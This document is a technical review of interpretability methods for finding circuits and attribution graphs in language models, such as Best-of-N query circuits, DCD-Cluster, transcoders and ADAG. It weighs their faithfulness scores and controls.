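The last two steps have to be repeated for every circuit size, which is slow for a whole curve. Two shortcuts start from the winning circuits at a few sizes. Interpolated Best-of-N takes the winner at the next smaller size and adds the highest-scoring edges from the next larger winner until it reaches the target size. BoN-CSM makes a single ranking of edges, starting with those in the smallest winner, then the new edges from the second smallest, and so on, with attribution scores setting the order within each group. Neither shortcut requires running the model again to build a new circuit.

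On MMLU, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 percent of the model, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges, or 52 percent, to match that. Averaging the edge scores over the question and its paraphrases didn't help, perhaps because it lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording. The shortcuts did worse than full Best-of-N but better than both baselines. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where 5,000 edges are only 0.3 percent of the model, the average NDF was 0.4.

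Wu and Barez summarise the main result, an NDF of 0.6, as recovering about 60 percent of the model's performance. This description is loose because the average could come from circuits that all miss by 40 percent of the gap, in either direction, or from a mixture in which 60 percent are perfect and 40 percent are useless. Random circuits also score between 0.1 and 0.2 on these questions instead of 0, because some come close to the model's preference by luck.

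The method is fast enough to use on a single question. On MMLU astronomy, it took an average of 132 seconds, compared with 9.5 seconds for ordinary EAP-IG. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, took about five hours for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large.

### Does the best circuit fit the mechanism or the score?

Best-of-N uses the same score on the same question both to choose a circuit and to report its quality, which overstates how good the chosen circuit is. If each of ten circuits had an independent 10 percent chance of matching the model by accident, at least one would match 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Because Best-of-N reports the highest score, adding paraphrases can only raise that score or leave it unchanged.

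*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that a circuit can compute something very different from the full model and still give the same output on a single input. The 31-edge circuit that scored better than much larger ones on the same prompt may be an example of such an accidental match. To guard against these matches, the paper gives each circuit size the worst score found at that size or any larger one. Best-of-N does nearly the opposite, since it selects the best-scoring circuit separately at each size.

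As one of several controls, Wu and Barez drew ten random sets of edges and kept the best. On MMLU astronomy, its score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so luck alone can't explain a score of 0.6 with 5,000. At larger sizes, though, the best of ten random circuits beat EAP-IG on the original question up to about 200,000 edges. Choosing the best of ten clearly helps by itself, so comparing Best-of-N with a method that gets only one attempt exaggerates the value of the paraphrases.

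Two other controls are more worrying. The researchers made ten slightly different circuits without any paraphrases, either by adding random noise to the edge scores or by swapping 10 or 30 percent of the edges for random ones. Both methods also produced some small circuits with good scores on the astronomy questions. Paraphrases worked better, so the meaning of the question seems to help. But part of the improvement comes from trying several variations of any kind and keeping the best.

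The interpolated circuits give a little evidence in the other direction. Wu and Barez tested them at sizes where they had not chosen a winner, and the circuits still beat the baselines, so their quality doesn't depend entirely on selecting for the score at that exact size. However, the interpolated circuits were built from winners on the same question.

The researchers also checked whether circuits from different wordings share edges. For one IOI prompt, they compared the task circuit, the prompt's own circuit and circuits from five paraphrases, each limited to 500 edges. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. This is good evidence that edge attribution keeps finding part of the same mechanism. It is weaker evidence about Best-of-N, because the 66 edges are in every circuit and so can't explain why one did better. The IOI "paraphrases"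 are also other prompts from the same dataset, so this check doesn't show how much circuits overlap for real rewordings of an exam question.

Next, they removed each query circuit from the model and tested the remaining edges, which scored about as badly as random circuits. This suggests that the removed edges were necessary. But removing circuits from the weaker methods had the same effect, so the test doesn't distinguish a good query circuit from a bad one. It would be useful to compare these results with removing the same number of edges, chosen either at random or from the weaker methods' circuits.

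The most convincing control measures an outcome that wasn't used in the selection. Wu and Barez took 50 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly prefers the stereotyped pronoun, such as "he" after a sentence about a doctor. They made ten circuits for each prompt and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. They then compared the features in each prompt's best and worst circuits. Features are learned directions in a model's activations that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Switching off the gender-related features found in the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for those found in the worst. The reduction per feature was also larger for the best circuits, so the difference isn't just due to their having more of these features.

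In a second version, they made one circuit per prompt instead of choosing from ten. The 27 circuits with an NDF above 0.8 led to a drop of 0.91 logits, and the other 23 led to a drop of 0.32. The high-scoring group started with a slightly stronger bias, 3.4 logits compared with 3.1, but this difference is too small to explain the result.

A high NDF therefore seems to reflect something about the model beyond the score itself. But the effects on probability were small, and the best circuits' features reduced a bias of 0.54 by only 0.06. The experiment also used short, simple prompts in a small model, and didn't test whether the highest-scoring of ten circuits is better than the circuit from the original prompt.

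None of these experiments scores the winning circuit on a wording that wasn't used to choose it. A researcher could do this with little extra work by writing more paraphrases, choosing the winner without them, and then measuring its NDF on each one, provided that the model gives the same answer to all of them. A different replacement for the question, such as an unrelated question with the same options, would show whether the circuit depends on the particular corrupted input. Running the noise version with the same number of attempts would show how much the paraphrases add. Until someone runs these tests, 0.6 is best read as the score of the best circuit found, and it probably overestimates how well that circuit explains the answer.

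Even a well-tested query circuit would be hard to use as an explanation. A circuit of 5,000 edges is too large for a person to read, and Wu and Barez had to interpret even a 100-edge circuit by hand. Their method also covers only single-token answers, so researchers can use it to look for the edges behind the choice of "A" in the sarcoidosis question, but not those behind a paragraph of medical advice.

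## Grouping inputs by mechanism before averaging

Finding a separate circuit for every question avoids averaging, but researchers learn little from each circuit about other questions. A compromise is to sort inputs into groups that seem to share a mechanism and find one circuit per group. Rai and colleagues proposed this in 2026, after an experiment in which one faithful circuit covered two unrelated tasks.

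### One circuit for two tasks

They mixed 300 sums such as "10 + 50 =" with 300 entity-binding prompts that each list two objects in two boxes. They then used EAP-IG to find a single circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5 percent of edges, and scored it on held-out prompts from each task:

| Circuit found on | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
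| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, though its 0.10 advantage on entity binding is about the size of the noise floor for such prompts. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

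Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 percent are in both single-task circuits, 15 percent are only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 percent are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent are in neither. Each of the three circuits contains 5 percent of the model's edges, so the mixed circuit keeps only 43 percent of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it scores the same on arithmetic. Arithmetic evidently requires less than 5 percent of the model's edges, so a circuit of this size can support a second task. In a smaller circuit, better performance on one task might mean worse performance on the other.

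The team tested ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. The evidence is weaker for some pairs. In Qwen, the circuit for IOI mixed with sequence completion scored 0.46 on sequence completion, but the circuit for IOI alone scored 0.47. With plain EAP, the circuit for arithmetic mixed with entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. A search can therefore merge two mechanisms without any sign in its output, but it doesn't always merge them.

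The two tasks don't have to be equally common either. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture with only 30 percent IOI prompts reached 88 percent of the IOI circuit's own score on IOI. The single circuits that scored well on grade-school science questions could likewise combine several mechanisms. But a mechanism that very few inputs use may contribute too little to the average to appear in the circuit.

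### Data-driven circuit discovery

The team's remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), adds a grouping step before the usual search. They tested a version called DCD-Cluster, which works as follows:

1. Score every edge with EAP-IG, separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that holds 99 percent of the total absolute score. Record a 1 for each of these edges and a 0 for all others. With invented scores of 60, −30, 9, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three edges hold 99 of the total 100, so the record is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.
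3. Compress each record, which has about a million entries in Llama, to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which the records differ most.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, which assigns each prompt to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
5. Choose K by repeating step 4 for every value from 2 to 20 and comparing the results with random data.
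6. Find one circuit per group in the ordinary way and test it on held-out prompts.

Step 5 uses the gap statistic:

gap(K) = average of log W(K) over random datasets − log W(K) for the real data

Here W(K) measures how far the points lie from the centres of their groups. More groups always make W smaller, even in data with no structure, so the gap statistic measures how much tighter the real groups are than groups in random points spread over the same range. The chosen K is the smallest whose gap is at least the next K's gap minus one standard error.

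Step 1 still needs a corrupted copy of every prompt. Each task in this study has its own rule for making these copies, so the groups may partly reflect those rules. Anyone applying the method to natural text should corrupt all the inputs in the same way, or at least check whether the groups simply match the type of corruption.

### Where grouping beats random splits

In all three models, every group the method formed contained prompts from only one task, although the method had no access to task labels. In GPT-2 small, it sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into four IOI groups and three sequence-completion groups. Circuits from the IOI groups scored well on IOI and near zero on almost all of the other prompts, and the reverse was true for the sequence-completion circuits. Random groups of the same sizes contained both tasks, and their circuits worked about equally well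 on both.

This is an easy test, because a person could separate these tasks by their wording. Random groups are also a weak comparison. A comparison with groups based only on the prompts' text would show whether the edge scores add any useful information.

Differences within a task are harder to find. The gap statistic chose too many groups here, typically ten when there were only two or three variants, so the researchers set the number of groups to the true number of variants. Someone with unlabelled text wouldn't know this number.

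Given the right K, the method largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transfers to the other. All of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent for random groups. Scores on held-out prompts were less clear. Different circuits covered different variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random groups produced the same pattern in two.

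On the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random splitting. The pairs that transfer both ways may have no boundary to find, so this isn't a failure for them. But most pairs transfer in only one direction, and the method helps little with those.

A clean split between groups doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums written in symbols from questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?". Yet the circuit found on the worded questions scored 0.90 on the symbolic sums, close to the 0.93 scored by the symbolic sums' own circuit. The symbolic circuit scored slightly higher on the worded questions than the circuit found on them. These groups seem to reflect how the model reads the question more than how it adds. Rai and colleagues treat their groups as hypotheses, and the natural way to check them is to test each group's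 circuit on the other groups' inputs.

### Tracing why a head attends to a token

ACC++, introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, finds a circuit for each prompt without using a corrupted copy of that prompt. It looks for the reason an attention head at one token attends to another, for example why a name mover head at "to" attends to "Mary".

Before softmax, the head's score for this pair depends on the two residual-stream vectors, x at "to" and y at "Mary", and on a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ:

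attention score = Σ σₖ · (x · uₖ) · (vₖ · y)

A pair contributes a lot if "to" has a large component along uₖ and "Mary" has a large component along vₖ. Since x is a sum of what earlier components wrote, one can divide each contribution among those components. Suppose σₖ is 2, vₖ · y is 1, and x · uₖ is 3, of which an earlier head wrote 2.5. This pair of directions then adds 6 to the score, and 5 of that comes from the earlier head.

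A candidate signal is one component's output along one direction. The method uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, then removes them from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain why the head attends to "Mary". The same procedure on the other side finds the signals written at "Mary". To build a circuit, the method starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats the procedure on each earlier head that sent a signal.

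All of this uses activations from one forward pass. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, far smaller than the 5,000-edge query circuits in the previous section. But the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so it would miss part of any computation that relies on MLPs. The threshold is also a rule of thumb.

The researchers collected text on which each signal was strong and had a language model write a short description of it. A signal counted as interpretable if a language-model judge accepted its description significantly more often for that text than for random text. By this test, 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient because any significant difference in acceptance was enough to pass.

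### Families of prompts

The researchers traced a circuit for every IOI prompt that the model got right. The prompts used 15 wordings, with the two names in either order. The researchers then measured the Jaccard overlap between circuits, counting an edge as shared only if it used the same direction in both, and clustered the circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families based on which name came first, and the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller families based on the wording. A grouping found in one model may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same prompts.

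To compare the families, the researchers chose from each one the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. GPT-2's two representative circuits use the same name mover head (head 9 in layer 9), but the signals that reach it point in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". This cue doesn't help when the correct name comes first, and the head then relies on more general signals about repeated structure.

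DCD-Cluster also roughly separated the two name orders in GPT-2 small, using edge scores instead of signals. But the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for one order also transfers to the other, though not vice versa, which suggests that the circuits differ only partly. In Qwen and Llama, DCD-Cluster put both orders in the same group.

In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language. The components were largely the same across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. Circuits were also more alike for more closely related languages. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance (how distantly related two languages are) was 0.88, but this is weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs.

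### Grouping ordinary text without task labels

These prompts all come from known tasks, but researchers have also tried to find groups in ordinary text without choosing the groups in advance. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) describes an early method. For each token in a text collection, the method computes a gradient, which measures how the model's prediction error would change with each weight. It then clusters tokens with similar gradients, because the model may use the same internal parts to predict them. The method assumes that each prediction uses only one skill, which the paper calls unrealistic. For example, predicting the next word of the sarcoidosis question probably takes grammar, medical knowledge and attention to the earlier text.

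Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this clustering to find thousands of behaviours in Pythia-70M and then found a circuit for each one. Their circuits consist of features instead of heads and MLPs. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions:

activation = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

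Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active it is, b is a constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder does not capture, which was 1 to 15 percent of the variance. For text without a corrupted copy, they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. Zero is a more natural replacement for a feature than for a whole head, because most features are inactive on most inputs. They also summed each feature's effects over all positions before averaging across examples, as EAP does with edges.

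They measured faithfulness on four templates of subject–verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. These scores exclude the earliest layers, where features mostly respond to particular words. There is no reason to expect those features to carry over to prompts with other words, and this problem can only be worse on natural text. One circuit that the team labelled by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of just 0.21, so making a circuit small enough to read can remove most of its faithfulness.

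Agreement circuits overlapped strongly with each other when other words separated the subject from its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". They overlapped less with circuits for sentences where the verb directly follows its subject. This division could explain the two groups of templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, although the models and methods differ.

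The paper's best evidence outside templates comes from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was of one gender and every nurse of the other. After a person removed the features that seemed to be about gender, accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The features therefore reflected how the classifier worked, but this was a known task, not one of the automatically found clusters.

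### Finding groups of neurons in millions of prompts

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) grouped neurons instead of prompts. This avoids assuming that each prediction uses only one skill, because several groups of neurons can be active on the same prompt. The study used Llama-3.1-8B and ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

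For each prompt, one study took the model's most likely next token and scored every MLP neuron by its activation multiplied by the slope of that token's log probability with respect to that activation. It kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together much more often than chance would predict, and used a community-detection algorithm to find tightly linked groups.

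They tested the groups on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the KL divergence from the original prediction. A group explains a prompt, within some set of layers, if three conditions hold:

- Removing the group changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing all MLP neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping only the group in those layers nearly preserves the prediction (a divergence of at most 0.2).

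The last two tests also keep a few neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts.

After "an", one group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four of the common neurons gave a median of 0.053. This is strong evidence for a small mechanism that works across varied text.

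Such cases are still a minority. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts in at least one layer, and 3.3 percent in at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. The test is also lenient, because a prompt counts if any group passes on any tested subset of its layers, while attention and all other layers work normally. Most of the groups perform simple tasks, such as completing a common phrase, though some handle multiplication or copy a name from earlier in the text.

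*Gradient Atoms* (2026) gives another reason not to expect every group to be meaningful. It breaks gradients from training examples into 500 recurring patterns, of which only five scored above 0.5 for coherence and 457 scored below 0.1. The five were standard types of task, such as short factual questions and grammar correction.

Most of these methods explain only one next token. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) instead samples many continuations of a prompt and clusters them by their meaning and the internal components that contributed to them. Researchers don't have to choose a target answer first, and they can see whether similar answers came from different mechanisms.

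### Naming a group and assigning new inputs

A group is of little use until someone can say what it covers. People usually label a group by reading its strongest examples, but these can suggest a label that is too narrow. *ADAG* (2026), a method that groups and labels circuit parts automatically, was run on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and labelled one group "sums near 42". A plot of the group's activity over every sum showed that it was also active when the answer was near 140. It isn't possible to plot a group's activity over every natural text, so a similar error there would be harder to notice.

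Shilov and colleagues checked their "an" group in both directions, which is a good model for testing any label. Of the 20,339 prompts that the full group explained, 99.7 percent ended in "an". They then sampled prompts ending in "an" without regard to the group and tested whether the group mattered there. It mattered on most of them, but they also found an exception that the first check alone would have missed. The group did not matter on fixed phrases such as "to give you an", which the model completes with "example" even without the six neurons.

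Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new input to a group. The simplest way is to compute its edge scores and choose the group with the nearest centre. But k-means assigns every input to a group, even one that resembles none of them, so a researcher should set a maximum distance and leave inputs beyond it unassigned. A researcher could instead run every group's circuit on the input and choose the most faithful one, but one of many circuits may match by luck, as in Best-of-N sampling. Rai and colleagues use the highest faithfulness score only to check that the circuits together cover the data.

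A safer procedure is to assign new inputs to groups before looking at any faithfulness scores, then compare the assigned group's circuit with those of the other groups. If the assigned circuit is no better than the rest, the groups don't help predict which explanation applies. Shilov and colleagues used stricter tests, which require a group to be both necessary and sufficient within its layers. Their tests also allow an input to belong to several groups or to none, and about 90 percent of prompts belong to none of the groups found so far.

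## Attribution graphs: from one prompt to many

Researchers can build an attribution graph for any text. Unlike the methods described so far, attribution graphs don't require a corrupted copy of the prompt or a prompt from a known group. Their nodes are features that a person can try to interpret, rather than whole attention heads and MLPs. However, researchers have to train a second network to stand in for part of the model, and each graph describes only one prompt.

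### Replacing the MLPs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version of attribution graphs that most later work builds on. It relies on a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input through a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any token. A transcoder therefore approximates a computation, whereas the sparse autoencoders in the previous section rewrite an activation as a sum of features.

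Their transcoder is "cross-layer", which means that a feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can write to the imitated MLP outputs in that layer and every later one:

feature activations in layer k = JumpReLU(Eₖ · residual stream in layer k)

imitated MLP output in layer ℓ = Σ Dₖ,ℓ · (feature activations in layer k), for all k ≤ ℓ

E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the imitation while penalising active features.

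Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model builds up the concept over several layers, the graph doesn't show this.

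The team's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of varied test prompts. The test included only prompts that the model completes correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so the easiest cases don't inflate the figure.

### Building and pruning a graph

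Because the substitute changes the answer half the time, it explains individual answers poorly, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record what the transcoder misses at each layer and token, and add the missing part back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values on this prompt. The corrected version then reproduces the model's output exactly, and each feature's input becomes a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

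The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is

edge strength = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature receives input from two features on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and a "state" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so their edges are 2.0 and 1.2. An error node adds −0.2, which brings the input to "Texas" to 3.0, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold.

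Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 2.0 / 3.4, or 59 percent, of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies half the input to the answer "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" has a strength of 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.29. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output, and pruning keeps the most influential nodes and edges. On one prompt, a lenient setting kept 236 nodes and had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default kept 55 and scored 0.70. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph instead of from errors or pruned nodes.

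The graph is a hypothesis about the model, because the transcoder may reach the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether later features responded as predicted. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing the earlier feature had a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of how a change would spread were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse after many layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest, so these tests support the general outline of a graph more than its individual edges.

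### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention causes the most serious omission. The graph includes what a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the earlier token. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier token "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found that token.

Attribution graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, correctly chose option B, 1945, for the year the Second World War ended. Its graph traced the answer mainly to the letter "B" in the question and didn't show how the model chose that option. A graph for the sarcoidosis question in an earlier section would probably also leave out how the model chose between the four causes.

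Error nodes can also prevent a graph from explaining the model's behavior. When the team gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace why the model refused. Unusual text is common outside templates, and a transcoder is likely to imitate the model badly on text unlike its training data.

A third gap is that the graph contains only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why these features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so the analysis again needed a well-chosen second prompt.

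Length also makes graphs harder to use. With about a hundred active features per token, a 10-token prompt has around 1,000 feature nodes and a 1,000-token document has around 100,000. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the length. In a longer text, each attention head can also attend to more tokens, and the graph doesn't show why it attends to some rather than others.

Ameisen and colleagues write that frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important paths. A success rate on a fixed sample of natural prompts, broken down by prompt length, would help someone choose a method more than these general warnings do.

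### Adding attention back

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed QK attributions to explain where heads attend (Q and K stand for query and key). Like ACC++ in the previous section, the method splits a head's attention score before softmax into separate terms. It first writes the vectors at the two tokens as sums of features, which gives one term for every pair of features instead of one for every direction in the head's weights:

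attention score = Σ aᵢbⱼ · (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the attending token, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at the token it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key weights. The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge, so a reader can trace an edge to the heads that contribute to it and then to the features that directed those heads' attention.

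In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads respond partly to a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the attention calculation in a selected set of heads, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the total, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The researchers suppressed this feature on option B and added it to other options, and they report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

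The method has drawbacks. The researchers replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to keep the number of paths manageable, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may depend more on the particular prompt. The softmax also makes the attention each token receives depend on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to one token partly because another scored badly. Those other scores are available, but a person has to look through them. The published cases use short prompts, so it is unclear how well the method works when a head can attend to hundreds of tokens.

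### Why one graph covers one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did on a single run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

An attribution graph fixes the attention weights and error nodes at their values on one prompt and omits features that were inactive there. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt because the errors were added back, so the match is not evidence that the two would agree on other prompts.

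Keeping only the nodes that many graphs share often fails because the features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the problem worse, since their features tended to be more specialised. The review describes a similar result for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" in GPT-2, where some features that promote later years respond only to years ending close to 11. Two graphs can therefore have few nodes in common even if the model does much the same thing on both prompts.

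People deal with this by grouping related features by hand into "supernodes", such as all the features that promote "during". This is slow, and different people may group features differently. The methods below automate parts of the work, but only some of them compare different prompts. (The next section covers global weights, which don't depend on a prompt at all.)

### Grouping features by their responses to probe prompts

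In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group the features in one graph by testing them on other prompts. They use Gemma-2 2B and a public cross-layer transcoder. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts that resemble the original but change its content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A script then records where each feature is most active.

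On the Dallas prompt alone, one feature peaked on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the probes it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital", so it is better described as a feature that promotes "capital". Fixed rules based on patterns like this give each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name form a group.

To test the groups, the researchers tried to swap one entity for another, for example by suppressing the groups for Indiana and Indianapolis and boosting those for Minnesota and Saint Paul. They counted a swap as successful if the first piece of the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. Attention was free to change during these runs. The preprint reports 44,596 runs, while the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596.

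Each prompt involves three concepts, such as the city, state and capital, and the researchers tried all seven combinations of them. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps, first with the best combination and strength for each pair and then with the best single combination for the whole domain:

| Domain | Pairs | Best setting for each pair | One combination for all pairs | Random features |
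|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 0.7 |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 7.6 |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer, and their scores are also the best of several attempts, so luck can't explain the gap in the first three domains. The most influential features, chosen regardless of label, also did worse than the labelled groups in all four domains. Still, the first column overstates how well someone could do without trying many settings on each pair, so the second is a better guide.

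The automatic groups also worked about as well as groups labelled by a person. In a test with Dallas as the target, they redirected the answer from 40 of 49 other states, compared with 38 for the human-labelled groups.

These interventions are good evidence that the labels match what the features do, at least for facts about states and books. But each domain uses a single template, and the probes keep its structure by design. The rules depend on a list of English function words and failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words. Natural text would need probes that also vary the wording, and the method has not yet been shown to work with them.

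### Keeping edges that survive many pruning settings

A graph also depends on how strictly the researcher prunes it. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measures this by pruning the same graph several times with different thresholds. An edge's stability is the share of threshold settings in which it survives, and the "consensus" circuit keeps only edges that survive in all of them. The method adapts stability selection, a statistical technique that repeats an analysis on many subsamples of the data and keeps what is selected consistently, but *CIRCUS* varies the thresholds instead of the data.

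If each stricter setting keeps a subset of what the previous one kept, the consensus is just the strictest graph, so Parekh combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. On 50 short factual prompts in Gemma-2 2B and 20 in Llama-3.2 1B, the consensus was about 40 times smaller than all the surviving edges together.

Parekh also intervened on 20 prompts by replacing the consensus nodes' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer by 19.4 on average. Doing the same with an equal number of random nodes moved it by 6.8, and with nodes chosen to match the consensus nodes in influence, by 1.6. Replacing the activations of every node that survived in any setting moved it by 34.2, so the consensus nodes account for 57 percent of that effect.

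The nodes clearly matter, but the scores for the edges are harder to trust. The main score is supposed to be the share of the graph's total edge weight that a circuit keeps. In one analysis, the consensus keeps 78 percent and a separate set of less stable edges carries 45 percent, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100 percent.

For natural text, the larger problem is that every version of the graph comes from one prompt. An edge that remains at every threshold may still disappear when someone rewords the sentence. The same calculation could count how often an edge appears across paraphrases, though overly specific features would lower the count.

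### Describing a family of prompts automatically

*ADAG* directly combines graphs from different prompts. The graphs' nodes are the model's own MLP neurons, so it needs no transcoder. For each neuron on each prompt, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

Two neurons count as similar if both lists are similar. The method combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either value is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects on the answer. The method averages the combined similarity over every prompt whose graph contains both neurons, clusters the neurons, and uses language models to write and score a description of each cluster. If two neurons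 appear together on only one prompt, their similarity depends entirely on that prompt, which could often be a problem in varied text.

The most relevant experiment for natural inputs used about 150 rewordings of a message from an impatient user who has lost track of which pills to take. Llama-3.1 8B gave dangerous advice on some versions and not on others. The researchers traced all the versions and formed 20 clusters. They then switched off each cluster, or doubled its activity, on the original message and measured how often the advice was harmful. With no cluster altered, the advice was harmful 28 percent of the time.

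| Label of the cluster | Correlation with harmful advice across rewordings | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
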